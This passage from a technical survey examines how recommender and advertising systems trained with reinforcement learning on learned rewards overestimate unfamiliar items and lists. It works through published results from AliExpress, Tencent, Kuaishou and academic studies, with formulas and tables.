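*FlexRec* (2026) leaves the score unchanged and shrinks the advantage when the predicted reward is uncertain. In the four-candidate example, halving the target's advantage would change it from −0.40 to −0.20, whereas the lower confidence bound made it −0.74. Shrinking the advantage does less harm to an underestimated item, but it slows the rise of a rare item that deserves its high score. FlexRec adds up the uncertainties of the items in a ranking and ignores correlations between them, so it may understate the risk when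 a ranker's scores are wrong in the same way for many similar items.

Caution in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data can exploit reward errors more once they learn from new outputs. The study concerns reasoning tasks, so it suggests a risk for recommenders but is not direct evidence of one.

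Companies can also reward exposure separately. *OneTrans-GSR* keeps its ensemble penalty but adds a reward for diversity, new items and content that users haven't discovered, along with rules that adjust the final selection. Its lists still contained fewer novel items than the production system's, by 2.5% without the selection rules and 1.5% with them.

### Randomised traffic as training data

Bonuses and penalties change how a policy treats uncertain items, but only new feedback reduces the uncertainty. A company can collect this feedback by showing randomly chosen items on a small share of requests. It then knows the propensities and can use the feedback to correct the ranker, test its calibration or improve the predictions in a doubly robust estimate.

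Choosing items at random from a whole catalogue is rarely practical. Suppose a platform makes a billion showings a day and randomises 1% of them. With a million items, each gets ten random showings a day. Estimating a 5% click rate to within a standard error of 1 percentage point needs about 475 showings per item, which takes seven weeks. With a billion items, it would take 130 years. And if people click on random items 1% of the time instead of the usual 5%, the platform loses 0.8% of all clicks during the experiment. For comparison, Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in app stay time as significant.

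Randomising among the 100 or so candidates a system has already retrieved harms recommendations less than randomising over the whole catalogue, and it gives each candidate more feedback. If the system picks uniformly at random among 100 candidates on 1% of requests, each candidate has a propensity of at least 0.0001. A ranker trained to treat those candidates equally then needs no weight above 100. This doesn't help with items that the retrieval stage has already discarded.

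A reward model would benefit most from randomising the new policy's candidates, since those are the ones it has to score. The company would have to show some of them to real users and retrain the ranker as the policy changed. Both Gao, Zhang and colleagues and Zhang, Qiu and colleagues used KuaiRand's random showings only for testing, so their results don't measure how much a ranker would gain from training on them.

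## Rewards for whole lists in search, reranking and advertising

Random exposure can give each of 100 retrieved candidates some feedback, but it can't cover all the lists a platform could make from them. A search page or shopping feed shows several items together, and people's response to one item depends on the others. A reward for the whole list can reflect this, but nearly every list the policy proposes will be missing from the log.

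### The number of possible lists

For a reranking stage with $N$ candidates and $L$ places on the page, *GoalRank* (2025) gives the number of possible lists as

$$\frac{N!}{(N-L)!}.$$

There are about $3.7 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose and order 10 of 50 candidates. A platform that showed a billion new lists every day would need about 100,000 years to show each one once. Propensity weights can't make up for the missing data. Even if a platform only showed the same 10 items in random order, each order would have a propensity of about one in 3.6 million.

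A reward model for lists therefore has to infer the value of a new list from parts of old ones. If each item's contribution depends only on the item and its position, the log needs to cover 500 combinations of 50 items and 10 positions. If the contribution also depends on the item directly above, the log needs to cover about 22,000. A network that lets every item affect every other can represent more of user behavior, but the log constrains its scores for new lists much less.

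The larger space of lists also gives optimisation more errors to exploit. If the errors on different lists were independent and normal, the top score among $3.7 \times 10^{16}$ equally good lists would be an overestimate of about $8.4\sigma$, compared with $3\sigma$ for 512 candidates. The actual overestimate is smaller because lists with the same items share some of their errors and no policy searches the whole space.

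### AliExpress's evaluator and generator

*AliExpress Learning-To-Rank* (Huzhang, Pang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that trained a policy on a reward for whole lists, to capture effects that item-by-item scores miss. For example, adding a smaller but more expensive version of a product can make the original look like a bargain, which may increase sales even if nobody buys the smaller one.

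The system, EG-Rerank, has two main parts, an evaluator and a generator. The evaluator is a reward model that reads a list from top to bottom and predicts each item's chance of being purchased, given the items above it. The sum of these predictions is the list's expected number of purchases. The engineers trained the evaluator on logged lists, froze it, and then used it to train the generator, a policy that builds a list one item at a time.

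They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method whose clipping GRPO adopted. The algorithm evaluates a choice partway down a list by completing the list several times and standardising the reward against those completions, much as GRPO does within a rollout group.

A second version, EG-Rerank+, adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated lists from logged ones. The generator earns a bonus for lists that resemble the logged ones, which keeps it closer to the evaluator's training data. An ideal discriminator of the standard kind would output

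$$D(o) = \frac{p_{\text{log}}(o)}{p_{\text{log}}(o) + p_{\text{gen}}(o)},$$

where $p_{\text{log}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the probabilities of list $o$ in the log and in the generator's output. Since almost no generated list appears in the log, a real discriminator has to rely on features that lists share, such as the mix of prices. It also scores an excellent new list as low as an overrated one if both are equally unusual. A pessimistic reward would instead fall with the evaluator's own uncertainty.

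### Results in simulation and on live traffic

Huzhang and colleagues first tested the system on simulated shoppers, whose chance of buying an item depended on its appeal and on how different it was from the items above it. The log contained 400,000 lists of 15 items, and 300,000 of these lists were training data. The table compares EG-Rerank with RankNet*, the supervised reranker that AliExpress used at the time.

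| Method | Evaluator's score | True expected purchases | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankNet* | 5.59 | 5.54 | 0.05 |
| EG-Rerank | 7.36 | 6.96 | 0.40 |
| EG-Rerank+ | 7.37 | 6.97 | 0.40 |

EG-Rerank raised true purchases by about 26%, but the evaluator's overestimate became eight times as large. About a fifth of the apparent gain over RankNet* was therefore evaluator error. Exposure bias didn't cause this error, because the logged lists were uniformly random. A finite log and a policy optimized for high scores were enough to produce it. The discriminator made almost no difference, which isn't surprising because it favors lists that resemble the log, and the logged lists were random.

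The live tests on AliExpress's search engine used about 100 million lists from two weeks of production logs. Before each test, the engineers scored the competing systems with an evaluator that hadn't been used as the reward.

| Comparison | Change in separate evaluator's score | Change in conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| RankNet* against no reranking | +15.2% | +5.96% |
| EG-Rerank against RankNet* | +9.94% | +2.22% |
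| EG-Rerank+ against EG-Rerank | +0.81% | +0.63% |

EG-Rerank beat RankNet* on 13 of 14 days, so its 2.22% gain is convincing. But EG-Rerank raised the evaluator's score 4.5 times as much as it raised conversions. The ratio was 2.6 for RankNet*, which hadn't been trained on an evaluator's scores. A second evaluator trained on similar logs can share the first one's errors, so it is only a weak check on a policy that has exploited them.

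The discriminator's gain of 0.63% is less certain. The daily results had a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points over eight days. If the days were independent, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, which puts the gain a little over two standard errors from zero. A gain is consistent with the idea that staying near the logged lists makes the evaluator more reliable, but the test doesn't rule out other explanations.

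The team also checked whether the evaluator scored logged lists above reversed or shuffled versions of the same lists, which it did nearly every time. This is a poor test of its accuracy on new lists, because an evaluator that gave higher scores to any ordering typical of the old system would also pass. The evaluator was less accurate at distinguishing lists with a purchase from lists without one, which it did correctly 87% of the time.

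Later designs still separate the generator from the evaluator. *Comprehensive List Generation for Multi-Generator Reranking* (2025), from Kuaishou, uses an evaluator to choose among lists from several generators and describes it as a supervisor that "accurately estimates" how the lists will perform. Adding generators gives the evaluator more lists to choose from, which makes it more likely to choose one whose performance it overestimates.

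### RewardRank's utility model

In *RewardRank*, Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025) train a ranking model by gradient descent directly on a learned reward, instead of using reinforcement learning. They first train a utility model on logged lists to predict whether the user will click on or buy anything in the list. They then freeze it and train the ranking model, which scores each item and sorts the items by score.

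Sorting is a problem for gradient descent because a small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged. The researchers therefore use a soft permutation, in which each position holds a blend of items instead of a single item. If $s_\ell$ is item $\ell$'s score and $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score, the weight of item $\ell$ in position $k$ is

$$P_{k\ell} = \frac{\exp\big(-|s_\ell - s_{(k)}|/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big(-|s_j - s_{(k)}|/\tau\big)}.$$

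With scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0 and $\tau = 0.5$, the first position holds a blend of about 72% the first item, 27% the second and 1% the third. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the blends become single items. The utility model learned from real items, but during this training it scores blends that no user could have seen. Bhatt and colleagues hypothesise that rankings learned this way still do well once real items replace the blends.

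They also reduce the influence of lists on which the utility model was wrong. For logged list $i$, let $u_i$ be 1 if the user clicked on something and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat u_i$ be the predicted probability. The training weight is

$$w_i = 1 - \lambda\,|u_i - \hat u_i|.$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, the value they chose, a list with a predicted probability of 0.3 has a weight of 0.51 if the user clicked and 0.79 if not. This weight multiplies the predicted reward of any new order the ranking model produces for the same items.

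### Whether errors on logged lists carry over to new ones

Bhatt and colleagues use this weighting because they conjecture that if the utility model is wrong about the list a user saw, it will also be less reliable for other orders of the same items. This is plausible when the errors come from the query or the items. For example, a model that handles a rare search term poorly may make inaccurate predictions about every list returned for that search. But errors can also come from the order itself, so a correct prediction for one order doesn't show that the model would be right about the reverse order.

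A bigger difficulty is that one click is a very noisy measure of the model's error. If the true probability of a click is $p$, the average difference between outcome and prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|u - \hat u| = \hat u + p\,(1 - 2\hat u).$$

The table applies this to lists for which the model predicts 0.3.

| True probability of a click | Average difference | Average weight at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
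| 0.1 (model too high) | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 (model correct) | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 (model too low) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Lists that the model overestimates get more weight on average than lists it predicts correctly. The same happens for any prediction below 0.5, and purchase probabilities in real shops are usually far below that. The weighting could therefore strengthen the kind of error that a policy exploits most. The weighting also depends on the utility model's errors on its own training data. If the model has memorised which lists got clicks, those errors are close to zero and every weight is close to 1.

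Even a perfect weight would not correct the reward, because every order for a given search gets the same multiplier and the utility model still scores the same order highest. The weight can help only by changing how much each search influences the parameters shared across searches.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the method with two simulated users. The first was a position-based click model fitted to searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The second was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which read lists of eight Amazon products and decided whether to buy anything. They instructed it to be frugal and to dislike adjacent items of the same brand or colour. The table shows the share of lists that led to at least one click or purchase.

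| Ranking method | Baidu, clicks | Amazon, purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.475 | 0.497 |
| Best standard method (PiRank) | 0.525 | 0.528 |
| RewardRank without the weighting | 0.533 | 0.551 |
| RewardRank, λ = 0.7 | 0.536 | 0.561 |
| RewardRank, λ = 1 | 0.533 | 0.553 |
| Best possible | 0.553 | not known |

Most of the improvement comes from the utility model. The weighting adds 0.003 on Baidu and 0.010 on Amazon. The Amazon difference is little more than the reported spread of 0.007 to 0.008. The Baidu difference is several times the spread, but it disappears when $\lambda$ is 1. The researchers describe the improvement as slight.

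Neither test provides much evidence about the conjecture under exposure bias. The Amazon lists were random orderings, five for each search, so no earlier system had shaped them. The Baidu lists came from a production search engine, but the simulated user did not react to combinations of items, so the best list orders documents from most to least relevant, as an ordinary item-by-item ranker would.

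Researchers could test the conjecture directly in the Baidu simulation, because the true click probability of every order is known. They could calculate the utility model's error on each logged list and on several new orders of the same documents, then see how strongly the errors are related. Bhatt and colleagues plot predictions against true values and colour the points by weight, but they don't report how strongly the errors are related.

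Reranking can also give weak results with a good reward if the policy explores the possible lists poorly. A policy-gradient method that used the same kind of utility model and sampled ten lists per search reached only 0.501 on Baidu and 0.489 on Amazon, where it ended below the random order it started from.

### Separating exposure from value in ReAlign

*ReAlign*, from the finance company Intuit Credit Karma, combines its separate estimates of exposure and value into a reward for the whole list. For a list of $n$ items, the reward is

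$$r(u,L) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t\, v_t, \qquad p_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t-1}(1-h_j),$$

where $v_t$ is the value of the item in position $t$ if the user sees it, $p_t$ is the probability that the user gets that far, and $h_j$ is the probability that a user who has reached position $j$ leaves there. If 20% of the remaining users leave at each position, 51% reach the fourth. An item with a value of 0.30 then contributes 0.15 in fourth place and 0.30 in first.

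This goes beyond a position-based examination model because the chance of leaving can depend on the user and the list. The reward model can also use what it has learned about an item in one position to score it in another. For a new list of familiar items, the logged data therefore support this approach better than a single score for the whole list. However, the split doesn't add information about an unfamiliar item, and each value can still depend on the other items in the list.

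To learn $p_t$, engineers need to know where users stopped looking, which the two public datasets in the study don't record directly. For Avito, a Russian classified-ads site, the researchers assume that each user saw every ad down to the last one they clicked and none below it. An ad in the last position then counts as seen only if the user clicked it. If 10% of users click it, the training data record that 10% of users reached the ad and that all of them clicked.

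The product of exposure and value, 10%, is right for the logged position, but a value of 100% would be far too high if the policy moved the ad to the top. The value network also receives the position as an input, which may reduce this error.

ReAlign first trains the policy to imitate logged lists. The reward model then scores a pool of lists that includes logged ones, the policy's own proposals and lists from other rerankers. ReAlign standardises the scores within the pool, as GRPO does, but then converts them into target probabilities proportional to $\exp(\tilde r)$, where $\tilde r$ is the standardised score. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03 give the best list a target of about 71% of the pool's probability and the worst about 5%. This part of the loss stops changing the policy once the policy matches those targets, so it can't move all the probability to an overestimated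 list. A second part, which contrasts higher-scored lists with lower-scored ones, has no such stopping point.

ReAlign follows *GoalRank* in arguing that standardising scores makes training robust to bounded errors. If no score is wrong by more than $b$, two lists whose scores differ by more than $2b$ must be in the right order. But standardising the scores doesn't change their order, so the protection comes from the size of the gaps between them. No value of $b$ is known for lists unlike anything in the log.

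On KuaiRand, the second stage raised nDCG from 0.831 to 0.855. Leaving out standardisation lowered the final nDCG only to 0.853, while removing the exposure part of the reward model lowered it to 0.834. All these tests were offline, so they don't show how users would have responded to the new lists.

### Tencent's simulator for advertisements

In advertising, a policy can propose items that are missing from a user's log even when it recommends only one at a time. *GPR* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative system that selects from tens of millions of ads for Weixin Channels, Tencent's video service. The system uses Semantic IDs and blocks codes for ads that don't exist, have run out of budget or aren't aimed at the user.

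The engineers built a simulator from recent snapshots of the production system so that they could train the policy on ads the old system didn't show. The simulator contains the same search indices, features and business rules, and copies of the models that predict clicks and conversions. For each request, the policy generates about 40 ads. The copied models score them, and the reward combines expected revenue with other predicted outcomes such as clicks. GPR standardises these rewards across the 40 ads, as GRPO does.

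The simulator, which the engineers describe as high-fidelity, uses the click and conversion models to simulate users. It therefore repeats those models' errors exactly, even if it reproduces the production system very closely. If an advertiser pays for each conversion, the errors also multiply. Suppose an ad has a bid of €20, a click rate of 1% and a conversion rate of 5%, which makes it worth €10 per thousand showings. If the models overestimate both rates by half, the reward is €22.50.

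GPR also rewards the early codes of an ad, so that the policy doesn't abandon a whole category because one ad in it scored badly. The reward for a code is

$$r_\ell = \alpha_\ell \max\Big(0,\; P_\ell(z_\ell) - \frac{1}{|S_\ell|}\sum_{t \in S_\ell} P_\ell(t)\Big),$$

where $P_\ell(z_\ell)$ measures how often the chosen code appeared in recommendations to which this user responded well, $S_\ell$ is the set of permitted codes and $\alpha_\ell$ is a small constant. A code that the old system never showed the user has $P_\ell = 0$ and can't earn this bonus. The simulator thus gives new ads a chance, but the bonus favours categories in which the user has already had some exposure.

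Reinforcement learning raised the average simulated value of the 40 ads from 0.241 to 0.263, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest value in each group rose much more, from 0.620 to 0.762 on average. Selection favours overestimates most at the top score, and the simulator has no independent measure to distinguish a better ad from a larger error. Zhang and colleagues warn that simulated gains don't translate directly into revenue.

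On live traffic, the first version of GPR raised the value of goods sold through ads by 2.11% over the old cascade. Replacing its training on pairs of ads ordered by predicted reward with reinforcement learning in the simulator added 0.70%, which is good evidence that the predicted rewards were useful overall.

The first version also raised sales from ads no more than three days old by 2.97%, compared with 1.65% for older ads. This is encouraging because new ads have little feedback, but content-based codes could have produced much of the gain even with an inaccurate reward. The company doesn't report results by ad age for the later reinforcement learning step. GPR has no discriminator or uncertainty penalty to limit the influence of scores for unfamiliar ads.

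### Advertisements that the policy writes

The problem is worse for a language model that writes ads, because none of its candidate ads has been shown to users. A click model used as the reward has to score new text based on the wording of earlier ads, and that wording varies with the company that chose it.

Suppose a famous brand has a click rate of 4% and mentions free delivery in 80% of its ads, while an unknown brand has a click rate of 1% and mentions it in 20%. Both get the same number of showings, and the phrase has no effect on clicks. Ads with the phrase will have a click rate of 3.4%, against 1.6% for the rest. A click model without the brand as an input would predict that adding the phrase more than doubles the click rate, and a policy trained on its predictions would learn to promise free delivery in every ad.

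Adding the brand as an input would fix this example, but wording also varies with the product, the season and the audience. Training the click model on different versions of the same ad, shown at random to similar people, would remove these differences. The resulting reward would be most reliable for edits like those advertisers had already tried, and much less reliable for a style of ad none of them had written.

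## Training on logged feedback instead of a ranker

A click model that scores newly written ads must predict how people will respond to text nobody has read. Engineers can avoid relying on such predictions by rewarding the policy only with logged responses, such as ratings, purchases or viewing times. The policy then has no learned score to exploit. However, the log contains responses to very few of the items a policy could recommend, and any training method has to make some assumption about the rest.

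### A reward model that loses to simple averages

Chidambaram and colleagues compared the two approaches on film ratings from MovieLens, book ratings from Amazon and private data from Netflix. They started from HSTU, a generative recommender that learns to predict each user's next item. To build the reward model, they added a small network to HSTU to predict how a user will rate an item. They compared the reward model's mean squared error with that of three averages.

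| Dataset | Average of all ratings | User's average | Item's average | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 1.239 | 1.078 | 0.918 | 1.217 |
| MovieLens 20M | 1.094 | 0.955 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Amazon Books | 1.187 | 1.158 | 0.729 | 1.107 |
| Netflix | 2.568 | 2.412 | 2.568 | 2.486 |

On MovieLens 1M, predicting each film's average rating reduces squared error by 26% compared with always predicting the overall average, while the reward model reduces it by 2%. The reward model never has the lowest squared error on any dataset, but it has the lowest absolute error on Netflix and, narrowly, on MovieLens 20M. The researchers attribute this to sparse data. The average user in the Amazon dataset has about 14 interactions in a catalogue of nearly 700,000 books, so the model has to extrapolate for almost everything it scores.

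Squared error is an imperfect test of a reward model because it includes errors shared by all of a user's candidates, which cancel in training. The table therefore shows that the model predicts ratings poorly, but not how well it ranks a single user's candidates.

The researchers then trained policies on the reward model's scores with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Ratings don't come in such pairs, so the researchers had the policy generate two items and used the reward model's scores to choose the preferred one. The table shows the changes from the starting policy.

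| Measure | MovieLens 1M | MovieLens 20M | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, nDCG@10 | −76.8% | −33.6% | −71.3% |
| PPO, reward model's score | +15.8% | +0.4% | +4.0% |
| DPO, nDCG@10 | −93.0% | −88.8% | −97.6% |
| DPO, reward model's score | −12.8% | +17.7% | +13.5% |

In four of the six cases, the score rose noticeably while accuracy collapsed, as one would expect from reward overoptimisation. Chidambaram and colleagues write that PPO and DPO reached the highest scores on all four datasets, but in their results both methods did so only on Amazon Books. On MovieLens 1M, DPO lowered the score as well as the accuracy. A policy that does worse on its own reward hasn't exploited that reward, so the drop in accuracy must have another cause, such as unstable training. PPO's drop in accuracy on MovieLens 20M is also hard to attribute to reward hacking, since the score hardly moved.

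These collapses are far larger than the drop at JD.com, where plain GRPO lowered HR@10 by about 6%. One likely reason is that the reward model is a shallow addition to the policy's own network, whereas a production ranker has its own features and far more training data. The researchers also trained for a long time, up to 30 passes through the data on MovieLens 1M. They expect PPO and DPO to do better where a reward model generalises well. Their experiments show how badly a weak reward model can damage a policy, but provide little evidence about how a good ranker compares with logged feedback.

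### Supervised training with exponential weights

Their alternative starts from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, $\pi^*(i \mid x) \propto \pi_0(i \mid x)\exp(r(x,i)/\lambda)$. Here $\pi_0$ is the logging policy, $r$ is the reward that users gave, and $\lambda$ has the role that $\beta$ had earlier. To bring a network $\pi_\theta$ close to $\pi^*$, one can maximise the average log-probability that it gives to items drawn from $\pi^*$:

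$$\sum_i \pi^*(i \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(i \mid x) = \sum_i \pi_0(i \mid x)\,\frac{\pi^*(i \mid x)}{\pi_0(i \mid x)}\,\log \pi_\theta(i \mid x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over items drawn from $\pi_0$, which are the items in the log. The ratio is

$$\frac{\pi^*(i \mid x)}{\pi_0(i \mid x)} = \frac{\exp(r(x,i)/\lambda)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The logging policy cancels from this weight, so engineers don't need to know any propensities. Dropping $Z(x)$ leaves the loss

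$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp(r_i/\lambda)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This is SFT with a weight on each example. With $\lambda = 1$, a five-star item counts about 7.4 times as much as a three-star item, and with $\lambda = 0.5$, about 55 times as much. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become equal and the method becomes ordinary SFT.

Dropping $Z(x)$ is harmless if the network can fit every user separately, but when users share parameters, dropping it gives generous raters more influence. With $\lambda = 1$, a user who rates everything five stars counts 7.4 times as much as one who rates everything three, although neither has expressed a preference between items.

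Chidambaram and colleagues compared these exponential weights with an older method that uses the reward itself as the weight. The table shows the change in nDCG@10 relative to the unweighted policy.

| Weights | MovieLens 1M | MovieLens 20M | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +10.2% | +5.4% | +6.4% |
| Exponential | +12.3% | +9.1% | +8.5% |

Both methods improve on the starting policy, and linear weights alone provide 59% to 83% of the gain. The advantage of exponential weights is least certain on MovieLens 1M, where it is about 16 more hits in the top ten among 1,530 test cases. On Netflix's data, nDCG@10 was 106% higher with exponential weights than with linear ones. PPO scored only 5% below linear weighting there, so it didn't collapse on every dataset.

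The tests count only targets that users rated at least 4.5 stars. Weighted training also emphasizes highly rated items, so some of the gain may come from matching the training data to the test. The study doesn't include a comparison with ordinary SFT on highly rated items alone, so it isn't clear how much the precise form of the weights matters.

### Exposure and noise in the weights

The logging policy $\pi_0$ cancels from the weights, but the policy they produce, $\pi^*$, still depends on it. Suppose the old system recommended one book 100 times as often as another, and users rate the second book a full star higher. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the extra star reduces that ratio by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the trained policy still recommends the first book about 13.5 times as often. It would recommend the second book more often only with $\lambda$ below about 0.22. The best results on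 the public datasets came with $\lambda$ between roughly 0.5 and 1.

The researchers argue that exponential weights, unlike linear ones, separate an item's quality from how often it appears in the log, but this holds only as $\lambda$ becomes small. For an item that never appears in the log, $\pi_0$ is zero and no value of $\lambda$ helps. A network may still recommend such an item if it resembles logged ones, but the item's probability comes from the network's extrapolation. The method gives the policy no information about unfamiliar items, which prevents the policy from exploiting overestimates of them.

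Recorded rewards are also noisy, because people rate the same film differently on different days. The earlier limit on the harm from random errors was derived for this case. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, Chidambaram and colleagues add a second limit that depends on $\lambda$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained policy is worse than the logging policy by at most

$$R_{\max}\big(e^{2\epsilon/\lambda} - 1\big), \qquad \epsilon = \sigma\sqrt{2\log(2N/\delta)},$$

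where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $N$ is the number of items. The proof has two steps. If no reward is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the noise multiplies each item's weight by a factor between $e^{-\epsilon/\lambda}$ and $e^{\epsilon/\lambda}$. The normalising constant changes by a factor in the same range, so no item's probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\epsilon/\lambda}$.

The formula correctly implies that noisier rewards call for a larger $\lambda$, but its numbers are too pessimistic to use. For MovieLens 1M, with noise of half a star and $\delta = 0.05$, $\epsilon$ is about 2.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the bound then allows a loss of about 650 stars on a five-star scale. Guaranteeing a loss of at most half a star would require a $\lambda$ of at least 51, and a five-star film would then count only 8% more than a one-star film. The researchers acknowledge that the bound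 can be very loose and recommend choosing $\lambda$ on validation data.

In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as $\lambda$ increased on all three public datasets. They take this as support for the theory, since small values of $\lambda$ should make training sensitive to noise. But accuracy could also fall at small values without any noise in the ratings, because only the top-rated examples keep any influence as $\lambda$ approaches zero. If a fifth of the ratings have five stars, training effectively discards the other four-fifths of the log.

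Noise can also favour items that divide opinion. Suppose every user gives one film four stars, while half give another film five stars and half give it three, for reasons the network can't detect. Both films average four stars, but with $\lambda = 1$ the second film's average weight is about 54% higher, because the exponential function raises the weight of a five-star rating more than it lowers that of a three-star one.

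### A recommender's score or a match with the log

When the log has no ratings, the simplest reward is 1 for generating the target and 0 for anything else. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* compares this match reward with three others. The first adds the larger penalties, described earlier, for probable wrong candidates. The second measures how similar a candidate's text is to the target's, and the third uses the raw score from SASRec. The policy was a language model with half a billion parameters that generated item titles. The table gives HR@10 on two Amazon datasets, with SASRec's own recommendations in the last row.

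| Reward | Industrial products | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Match with penalties | 17.07% | 11.25% |
| Match only | 17.05% | 10.86% |
| Text similarity to the target | 5.87% | 5.56% |
| SASRec's score | 8.89% | 4.37% |
| No policy, SASRec alone | 10.88% | 5.81% |

The policies trained on SASRec's score recommended less accurately than SASRec itself. During training, both that score and the similarity reward kept rising even when nDCG@10 fell. Similarity depends on the logged target, so a reward based on real feedback can still be a poor proxy for that feedback. A policy can get a high similarity score by recommending toys that resemble the target without ever recommending the target itself.

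SASRec's score looks much worse here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, where it lowered HR@10 on beauty products only from 8.51% to 8.43%. Those experiments started from a policy that had already undergone SFT. The results here for the match reward with penalties are identical to those reported for training from a base language model without SFT, so the reward had to teach the model the whole task. A match reward identifies the correct answer whenever the policy finds it, while SASRec's score reflects only what a weaker recommender has learned. The comparison therefore exaggerates the harm to expect in a production system that adds a ranker's score after SFT.

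In *MiniOneRec*, Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with Semantic IDs and with SFT before reinforcement learning. Replacing the ranking penalties with SASRec's score significantly reduced accuracy. They suspect reward hacking because the reward rose while accuracy declined.

The scale of the scores is another possible explanation. A match adds 1 to a candidate's reward, while the raw outputs of a network like SASRec can differ between candidates by several points. If the target's score is 2 points below a popular item's, the popular item still has the higher reward after the target gets 1 for the match. Rescaling the scores would test this without replacing the scorer.

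Both studies tested the match reward on the kind of target it rewards. Their catalogues were also small enough for the policy to find the target fairly often, which would rarely happen on a platform with billions of items.

### Feedback on the policy's own recommendations

A deployed policy can be trained on users' responses to its own recommendations, and Kuaishou's engineers partly trained the second version of OneRec this way. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives two reasons for no longer relying on a reward model alone. Generating and scoring candidates takes extra computation, so the first version could do it only for a small sample of users. The policy could also learn to exploit patterns in the reward model that didn't reflect real improvements.

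Watch time needs adjusting before it can serve as a reward. Someone who leaves a three-minute video after 40 seconds has probably lost interest, but raw watch time rewards that video twice as much as a 20-second video that someone watched to the end and probably liked. OneRec-V2 corrects for video length so that the reward reflects how much people liked the video. Any logged signal can misrepresent what people liked. Without a reward model, the policy can't exploit a model's errors, but it can still learn to recommend videos that get accidental clicks or have misleading covers if the recorded reward counts these as successes.

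Training also becomes less stable if some responses have negative weights. When a policy gives an item probability $p$, the gradient on that item's logit is proportional to $1-p$. The gradient fades as $p$ approaches 1 for a positive response, but it is strongest near $p = 0$ for a negative one, so training keeps pushing down an item that the policy has almost stopped recommending. The probability removed has to go to other items, which may include ones with no feedback. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that users typically like items without feedback less than the logged items, and give this as a reason to keep every weight positive.

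Kuaishou's engineers added adaptive ratio clipping to make the updates less variable. Chen and colleagues list the system's training method as Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization, which shrinks the update when a penalised code is already unlikely.

The engineers observed larger gains in live tests when the training data included traffic from OneRec's own recommendations. This is expected from the earlier comparison of losses, where the gap between the log and the policy's candidates disappears if the policy being trained also produced the log. A frozen ranker can overestimate an item indefinitely, but users who see the item and ignore it provide evidence against it. Items that the policy never shows still receive no feedback, so the new log has its own exposure bias, toward the items the new policy tends to recommend.

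OneRec-V2 raised app stay time by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite compared with the first version. OneRec-V2 also has a new architecture that needs 94% less computation, and the deployed model uses histories about six times as long as the earlier one did. The gains are therefore good evidence that the system as a whole improved, but they don't isolate the effect of replacing the reward.

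### A better top ten and a worse top 500

A log usually records one next item per history, so a match reward treats every other candidate as wrong. Chen and colleagues found that this can damage the recommendations after the first ten, which papers on reinforcement learning for recommenders usually don't report. Many deployed models pass a much longer list to a ranker. One search system at Taobao passes on 1,500 candidates. Kuaishou's OneSearch-V2 generates 512, but its published comparison with and without reinforcement learning covers only the first ten.

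The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with SFT on five Amazon datasets, then applied GRPO with the match reward and ranking penalties. For evaluation, they calculated the probability of every item in the catalogue for each test user, which gives the target's exact rank, instead of using beam search. They repeated the reinforcement learning three times on each dataset. The pattern is clearest for office products.

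| Measure | SFT | After GRPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 11.59% | 12.55% | +0.95 |
| hit@10 | 15.97% | 16.41% | +0.44 |
| hit@50 | 25.73% | 24.22% | −1.52 |
| hit@100 | 31.94% | 29.16% | −2.77 |
| hit@500 | 52.84% | 47.69% | −5.14 |

GRPO improved the first ten results, but a ranker given the top 500 candidates would receive the user's next item (the target) less often. About 22% of the targets in the SFT policy's top 500 dropped out of the top 500 after GRPO. Targets that SFT had ranked between 11th and 50th fell from a median rank of 26 to 44, and those between 51st and 100th fell from 72 to 136.

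The evidence is weaker on the other datasets. On industrial products, hit@500 fell by 1.5 points, a significant drop in all three runs. On beauty products, toys and sports goods, it fell by 0.49, 0.04 and 0.67 points, with 5,000 test users each. On every dataset, at least 14% of the targets in the SFT policy's top 500 dropped out, and on these three, nearly as many others entered. With that much turnover, a half-point change is only about one standard error. Hit@500 fell on every dataset, but only the drops on office and industrial products are clearly larger than chance.

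Chen and colleagues cite similar reports from industry. JD.com's GenRec system lost accuracy at 50 results when its engineers used GRPO without a check on relevance. Another paper, on a method called Reward Guided Decoding, reports a lower hit rate among 604 candidates after GRPO or DPO, even though the reward rose.

### Why plausible items lose out

Suppose a policy proposes black ink to many people who have bought a printer. One of them buys paper next, and another buys a cable. If that purchase is among the person's candidates, the match reward rewards it and gives the ink a negative advantage. Another printer owner buys ink next, but ink may not be among their 16 candidates. That history then produces no update, so nothing restores the ink's probability.

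With a plain match reward and 16 candidates, the target's advantage is about 3.87, as noted earlier, and each other candidate gets about −0.26. If an item is the target in a share $s$ of the groups that include it and produce an update, its average advantage is

$$3.87\,s - 0.26\,(1-s),$$

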